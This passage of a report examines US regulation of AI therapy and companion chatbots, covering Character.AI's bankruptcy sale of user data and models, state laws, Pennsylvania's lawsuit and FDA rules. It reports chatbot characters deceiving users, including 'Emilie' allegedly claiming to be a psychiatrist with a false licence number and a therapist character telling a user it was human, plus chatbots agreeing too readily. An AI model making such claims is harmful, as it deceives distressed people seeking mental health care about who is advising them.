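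On 20 November a larger group of 42 attorneys general formally objected to the sale. They asked the court to exclude, at minimum, children's conversations and other sensitive information. The company met part of this demand after the auction, when it said that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to Smirks and Pangs. It said the other accounts would transfer so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, and denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer".

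The concession depends on the company knowing its users' ages. The states believe that it wrongly recorded many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025, when its age checks were weak. The company's wording also leaves out users who have since become adults. Someone who confided in a therapist character at 16 and is now 19 may have an adult account that still contains those chats. The states had asked the court to protect chats that users created as minors, which would cover that person.

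Adults who used the therapist characters get even less protection. Their accounts transfer by default, though the company reminded users in October that they could delete their accounts or export their data.

Deletion may not remove everything, because the company trains its models on users' conversations and is selling the models too. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, pointed out that models can retain personal information from their training data and that people can sometimes extract it. He wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models. In 2022 the FTC addressed the same problem by requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with data collected from children under 13 through Kurbo's programme. The 42 attorneys general cited that case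 and asked the court to exclude models trained on the sensitive data. The company's promise about under-18 accounts does not mention the models, so Smirks and Pangs would receive them along with any information the models retain from minors' chats.

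## What did states, courts and the Food and Drug Administration do?

States did the most, and several now ban AI therapy or forbid companies to present chatbots as therapists. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a character that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The families whose cases Evans had cited settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether chatbots had harmed their sons. The FDA sought advice on mental health chatbots, but it can regulate one only if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat illness. Congress held hearings but passed no law.

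States license doctors, psychologists and counsellors, and can punish people who practise without a licence. They also have their own consumer protection laws, which their attorneys general can enforce without waiting for the FTC. Licensing law is often easier to use, because the state generally doesn't have to show that a reasonable consumer believed the impostor. Its weakness, which Prinstein described to the Senate, is that it doesn't protect the title "therapist". The new laws partly close that gap.

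### Laws on AI therapy

Illinois has one of the strictest laws on AI therapy. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban covers the service itself, so a company can't avoid it by calling the chatbot a coach.

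The Act also restricts clinicians, who may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. A therapist who gave a client a chatbot to use between sessions could therefore break the law. Illinois is stricter here than the APA, whose expert panel recommended using purpose-built apps alongside a therapist.

Rules in other states vary. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) surveys them and links each statute to its official text. Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. Nevada bans companies from presenting AI as a therapist or doctor. Tennessee has a single sentence on advertising. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before use, after a user has been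 away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. The last requirement addresses the exchange in which a Character.AI therapist told Harrison Dupré it was human.

California's AB 489 prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is providing an AI system's advice. It applies to the system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so a false claim of credentials that the model generates in conversation can break the law even if the company never advertised it.

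The main laws in force differ in who enforces them and what a violation costs:

| Law | In force | Main rule | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | 7 May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI; companies may not sell what users type | State consumer division; up to $2,500 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406 | 1 July 2025 | Companies may not present AI as a therapist or program it specifically to give mental health care | State health division; up to $15,000 per violation |
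| Illinois HB 1806 | 1 August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may conduct therapy | State licensing department; up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York companion law | 5 November 2025 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI and refer suicidal users to help | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California AB 489 | 1 January 2026 | AI may not imply that a licensed human is giving its advice | Licensing boards |
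| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a suicide protocol and disclose that they are AI | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | 1 July 2026 | Nobody may advertise AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 per violation; users can also sue |

Counts of these laws vary with the definition. Moen found six states with laws aimed at AI therapy, including Utah. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) leaves out Utah and adds Colorado and Maine. "Ban" overstates what some of these laws do. Tennessee's, for example, restricts only what people say about a product.

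Enforcement often depends on complaints. The Medical Board of California (2026) advises people to check that an online provider has a current licence, and to file a complaint if an AI system is impersonating a licensed provider. This helps users who are suspicious, but those who believe a character's claim to be licensed have no reason to complain.

### Laws on companion chatbots

A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots, whether or not they pose as professionals. Moen counted twelve such laws in eleven states. All of them require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York requires the AI notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's SB 243 requires it for adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Users the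 company knows are minors must also get a reminder every three hours to take a break.

These notices have the same weakness as Character.AI's disclaimers. The crisis rules should help more, at least when the system recognises a user's message as suicidal.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill the same day. The vetoed bill would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. Newsday quoted him as worrying that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" for young people.

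Eleven months later he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), a child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Depending on what the auditors test, an audit might detect a chatbot that agrees too readily over a long conversation, which a notice cannot do.

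### California's veto of the AI psychotherapy bill

State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, tried to go further in 2026 with SB 903. The January version was close to the Illinois law. By April he had narrowed it to how licensed professionals use AI, and later amendments widened it again (CalMatters, *SB 903*, 2026). The final bill barred anyone from advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot. It also required a licensed professional to review and approve any therapeutic decision made by AI.

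*As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reported that Padilla wanted to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy itself. AB 489 was already in force by then, but *SB 903*, an April analysis by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (2026), noted continuing concerns about platforms whose chatbots claimed to be licensed doctors and psychologists.

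California's SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Both votes exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the legislature almost never overrides one. The state therefore still prohibits chatbots from falsely claiming to be licensed humans, but it has no general ban on AI therapy.

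### Who is liable in Illinois?

Suppose an adult in Illinois tells a user-made "therapist" on Character.AI about panic attacks. The character says it has an Illinois licence and proposes a treatment plan.

The model is not a legal person, so only the company or the user who created the character could be liable. The state's licensing department would probably start with the company, which runs the service that produced the advice. The department would have to show that Character.AI had provided or offered therapy, which the Act defines as services "provided to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health.

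Character.AI would presumably answer that it provides fiction and warns users not to rely on it. The Act has no exception for entertainment or for services that carry a disclaimer. It exempts self-help materials, but only if they "do not purport to offer therapy", and a character that claims a licence and proposes treatment plainly purports to offer it. The company's best argument, which a court could accept, is that "provided to" refers to purpose and that its purpose was to entertain. A character's false claim to a licence is useful evidence that it offered therapy, but the Act doesn't penalise the claim separately.

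The character's creator might also be liable. Someone who wrote the description to attract distressed people has a weaker defence than someone who wrote it as a joke. But the creator may be anonymous or live in another country.

If the department won, it could impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The money would go to the state. The Act gives users no right to sue, so they would have to sue under another law, such as the Illinois consumer fraud statute. That statute requires actual damage, so a user who was deceived but suffered no loss would probably not receive any money.

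### Pennsylvania and Kentucky sue

Pennsylvania has raised a similar question under its existing medical licensing law. WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* reported that the state sued Character Technologies in the statewide Commonwealth Court on 1 May 2026. The state asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the company's chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and giving medical advice. It announced the case on 5 May, and the Shapiro Administration called it the first action of its kind announced by a governor.

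The case centres on "Emilie", a character whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient". A state investigator told Emilie that he felt sad and empty. According to Michigan Public, the lawsuit alleges that Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment and, when asked, said that judging whether medication might help was "within my remit as a Doctor". It also alleges that Emilie claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number.

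These are allegations, but the state can check the most important one against its own register. They also resemble the Consumer Federation of America's test a year earlier, in which a character made up a North Carolina licence. The harder issue is legal, and Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) describes it as whether a character can cross from roleplay into conduct the state regulates as medicine. If the court decides it can, Pennsylvania won't have to show that Emilie's advice hurt anyone.

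But a victory might not apply to most therapist characters. Psychiatrists are doctors, so Emilie's claims fall under medical licensing law. A character that calls itself only a "therapist" and never mentions medicine would be harder to challenge under that law.

The Consumer Federation of America welcomed the suit in *CFA Applauds Pennsylvania for Enforcing Their Unlawful Practice of Medicine Laws* and hoped that other regulators would follow. Texas had already opened an investigation of Character.AI over chatbots that pose as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

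Kentucky had sued the company first, in January 2026, accusing it of exposing minors to harm in violation of state consumer law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). That case is closer to the APA's worry about children than to its complaint about false licences.

Character.AI's bankruptcy complicates both suits. Bankruptcy normally pauses litigation against a company, but an exception lets governments continue to enforce their regulatory laws. Pennsylvania can therefore keep seeking its injunction, though it would have more trouble collecting money. The state sued the app's present owner, but the app may soon belong to Smirks and Pangs.

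### The families' settlements

The only significant ruling in the families' cases came in May 2025, when Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including one under the state's deceptive practices law. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech, but she declined to accept that at such an early stage. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she made no finding about what had caused Sewell Setzer's death.

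In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms. The settlements left open whether a company is responsible for its model's false claims to hold a professional licence, which Pennsylvania's case could now decide.

### When is a chatbot a medical device?

Under federal law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The FDA judges intent largely from what the maker says about the product. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is not a device. If two chatbots ran on the same model and gave the same advice about depression, the FDA would therefore regulate the one advertised as a treatment and probably not the other.

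This is why Evans could correctly say that therapist characters lacked FDA clearance without showing that they needed it. Stanford SPIRALS's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* lists a Character.AI "Licensed trauma therapist" among products that purport to provide mental health care. Treating trauma sounds like a medical purpose, but the FDA would face the same problem as the FTC in deciding who is making the claim.

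On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not yet authorised any. It asked the panel to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then how the risks would change if people could buy it without a prescription or if children used it. The APA addressed the meeting a week before it published its health advisory.

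The committee's advice does not bind the FDA, and the hypothetical chatbot it considered had a maker who wanted to sell it as a treatment, which Character.AI has never sought to do. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products but kept its basic approach of leaving low-risk products alone if they make no claim to treat disease. A company can still avoid the FDA's demands for evidence by making fewer claims about what its chatbot is for.

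In a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, 24 percent had used large language models for mental health purposes, according to Stanford SPIRALS. Many of these models are general-purpose chatbots whose makers do not sell them as treatment.

### What has Congress done?

Congress had passed no statute on AI therapy or companion chatbots by late October 2026, when Moen published his survey. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the risks and benefits of chatbots in November 2025, and its witnesses included the psychiatrist Wei (2025, *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D*). In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, urged Congress to hold chatbots to the standards of safety and transparency expected elsewhere in health care. Congress's research service published a report on companion chatbots in August 2026,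 and its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, published a "spotlight" called *AI Chatbots and Mental Health* in November.

The bill closest to the APA's requests is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify users' ages, and make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals.

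The states moved much faster. Their legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and enacted 16, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

### The case against these laws

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, objects to both age checks and separate state laws. ITIF argues that age checks take away people's privacy and anonymity, because a company has to check adults to find the minors. This matters especially on an app where people discuss their mental health. ITIF would also prefer one national standard because different rules in each state are expensive to follow, particularly for small companies.

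The attorneys general who want stronger age checks reply that asking users for a birthdate has already failed, since a child can type in any date. That is a good reason to check ages, but the privacy risk remains. A company that collects passports or selfies creates another set of records that someone could steal or that, as Character.AI's users have learned, might come up in a bankruptcy.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) describes the state rules as increasingly fragmented, though supporters of these laws can point out that there is no federal law for them to complicate. The rules on false licences hardly conflict, because a company can satisfy them in every state by making sure that its characters never claim to be licensed. Companies that openly offer AI therapy do face a conflict, because Utah permits a product that Illinois bans.

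Supporters have sometimes answered objections by attacking the people who make them. After Newsom's 2025 veto, Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by the industry. Lobbying may well have influenced him, but that does not answer his concern that no company could guarantee a model's behaviour well enough to keep serving teenagers. SB 1119's audits are a better answer because they require evidence of safety but not perfection.

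A more serious objection to bans like the one in Illinois is that they may push people towards worse products. A company that built a chatbot for therapy, tested it and described it honestly would have to withdraw it from the state, while a general-purpose chatbot that never mentions therapy could stay, even though the APA's experts found less evidence for that kind. Bans also don't supply more therapists. Senator Steve Padilla's own office acknowledged in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that nearly a third of Californians live where there are too few mental health providers. Utah's approach deals with this problem better, because it allows the specialised product and regulates the company's disclosures, advertising and handling of data.
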